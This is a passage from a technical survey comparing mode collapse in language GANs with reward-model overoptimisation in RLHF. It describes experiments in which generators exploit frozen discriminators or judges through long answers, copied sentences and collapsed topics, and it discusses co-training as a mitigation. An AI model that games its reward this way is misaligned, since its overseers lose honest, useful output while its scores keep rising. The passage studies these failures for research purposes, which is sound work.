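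In practice, strengthening the usual reverse KL penalty may not bring lost answers back. In *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL during training, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which indicates that the model was still missing part of what the reference model could write. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the penalty is weak and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a narrow model that is always right scores better than a broad one that is sometimes wrong.

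Successful optimisation can cause an RLHF model to collapse, whereas a collapsed GAN has fallen short of its objective, which is best met by matching the data.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

The closest link between the two settings comes from freezing a discriminator and using it as a reward model, as Chi and colleagues did with GAD. They trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch with a likelihood objective, then froze the student and trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs. Next, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. The student showed no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the discriminator was trained alongside it.

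The frozen discriminator was trained only on answers from one fixed student, so its training had probably never required it to penalise such long ones. A co-trained discriminator would be trained on them in its next batches. Both versions learned the same task from the same teacher, so this is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevented the failure.

However, co-training does not guarantee variety. In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues used a teacher whose outputs formed several clusters and a student that could represent only one bell-shaped cluster. Likelihood training spread the student across all the teacher's outputs, while GAD concentrated the student on the outputs it could reach.

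Bou and colleagues also tried a frozen judge in their experiment on biomedical abstracts, in which the generator's prompt did not include the subject. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the real one. Its prompt included the fact that the real abstracts were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but its abstracts did not become biomedical. By the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With the co-trained judge, the abstracts had ended up biomedical and about as varied as before.

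Some of the difference in results could come from changes other than freezing the judge. The co-trained judge was a different model, Qwen3-14B, trained for the task. It also gave each abstract a probability, whereas Haiku chose between two abstracts, which gave a reward of 0 or 1. Training included a KL penalty, which evidently did not stop the collapse.

### What carries over from GANs

| | Language GANs | RLHF with a frozen reward model |
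|---|---|---|
| Exploited cues | Stock phrases, repetition, length | Length, copied sentences |
| Change in length | Shorter or longer, sometimes back and forth | Usually longer |
| Loss of variety | Common, against the objective | Common, often favoured by the objective |
| Usual anchor | Likelihood updates on real text | KL penalty |
| Network that gets ahead | Usually the discriminator | The generator |
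| Sign of trouble | Scores of generated text near zero | Scores rising while quality falls |

The last two rows show why discriminator dominance mostly disappears. A GAN's discriminator can adapt to each improvement in the generator until it rejects everything, but a frozen reward model can't. The generator can only catch up with it and then move beyond the texts that the reward model can judge accurately. A larger reward model therefore helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment, whereas a larger discriminator made GAD slightly worse.

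Vanishing reward can occur without a dominant discriminator, because a frozen reward model may give nearly equal scores to all the answers a generator is likely to write, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### Are mode collapse and overoptimization separate problems?

GAN mode collapse may have little to do with overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model learned only from the original model's answers, while a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's new outputs. These frequent updates should reduce overoptimization, yet GANs still collapsed.

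Reward-model overoptimisation and mode collapse can each occur without the other. Best-of-$n$ sampling can overoptimise a reward model without changing the generator's weights, so the generator loses none of its variety. A model trained on an exact correctness check can settle on one correct solution and drop the others, even though its reward contains no error to exploit. Random drift can also make a generator collapse when its outputs earn equal rewards.

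Calling the problems "largely unrelated" is too strong, because they share a mechanism whenever the discriminator stays fixed for long enough. The generator then gets the most reward by repeating whatever the discriminator overrates, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014. Both failures occurred in the run that produced the oyster abstracts, where the reward rose while the abstracts had the wrong subject and almost no variety of theme. In Ziegler and colleagues' run without a KL penalty, the story generator likewise produced the same gibberish for unrelated stories. However, overoptimization explains only some of the collapses seen in GANs.

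### Hindsight and borrowed lessons

The resemblance between reward-model failures and those of language GANs does not show that reward-model researchers learned from the GAN work. Gao and colleagues mention discriminators alongside reward models as examples of fixed, learned measures that optimisation can exploit. But they base their analysis on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and do not draw on the GAN experiments. Most of this early work on reward models leaves readers to draw the parallel with language GANs in hindsight.

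Later systems explicitly combine the two lines of research. Chi and colleagues present GAD's co-trained discriminator as a way to address the exploitation of fixed reward models. Bou and colleagues cite the same weakness and skip updates to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong too quickly.

The most explicit borrowing from GANs is in music. Wu, Brade and colleagues (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone led it to repeat a few simple chords, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. They added a reward of $-\log(1 - D)$ from a co-trained discriminator, which could easily recognise the repetitive accompaniments.

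They also took precautions against discriminator dominance, citing the history of GANs and the work of Arjovsky and colleagues. For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five generator updates. After that, they updated it only when its recent average reward exceeded 1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63. Label smoothing reduced overfitting. In simulations and a study with 12 expert musicians, the system played more varied and more harmonious chords than reinforcement learning without the discriminator, and adapted faster to the melody.
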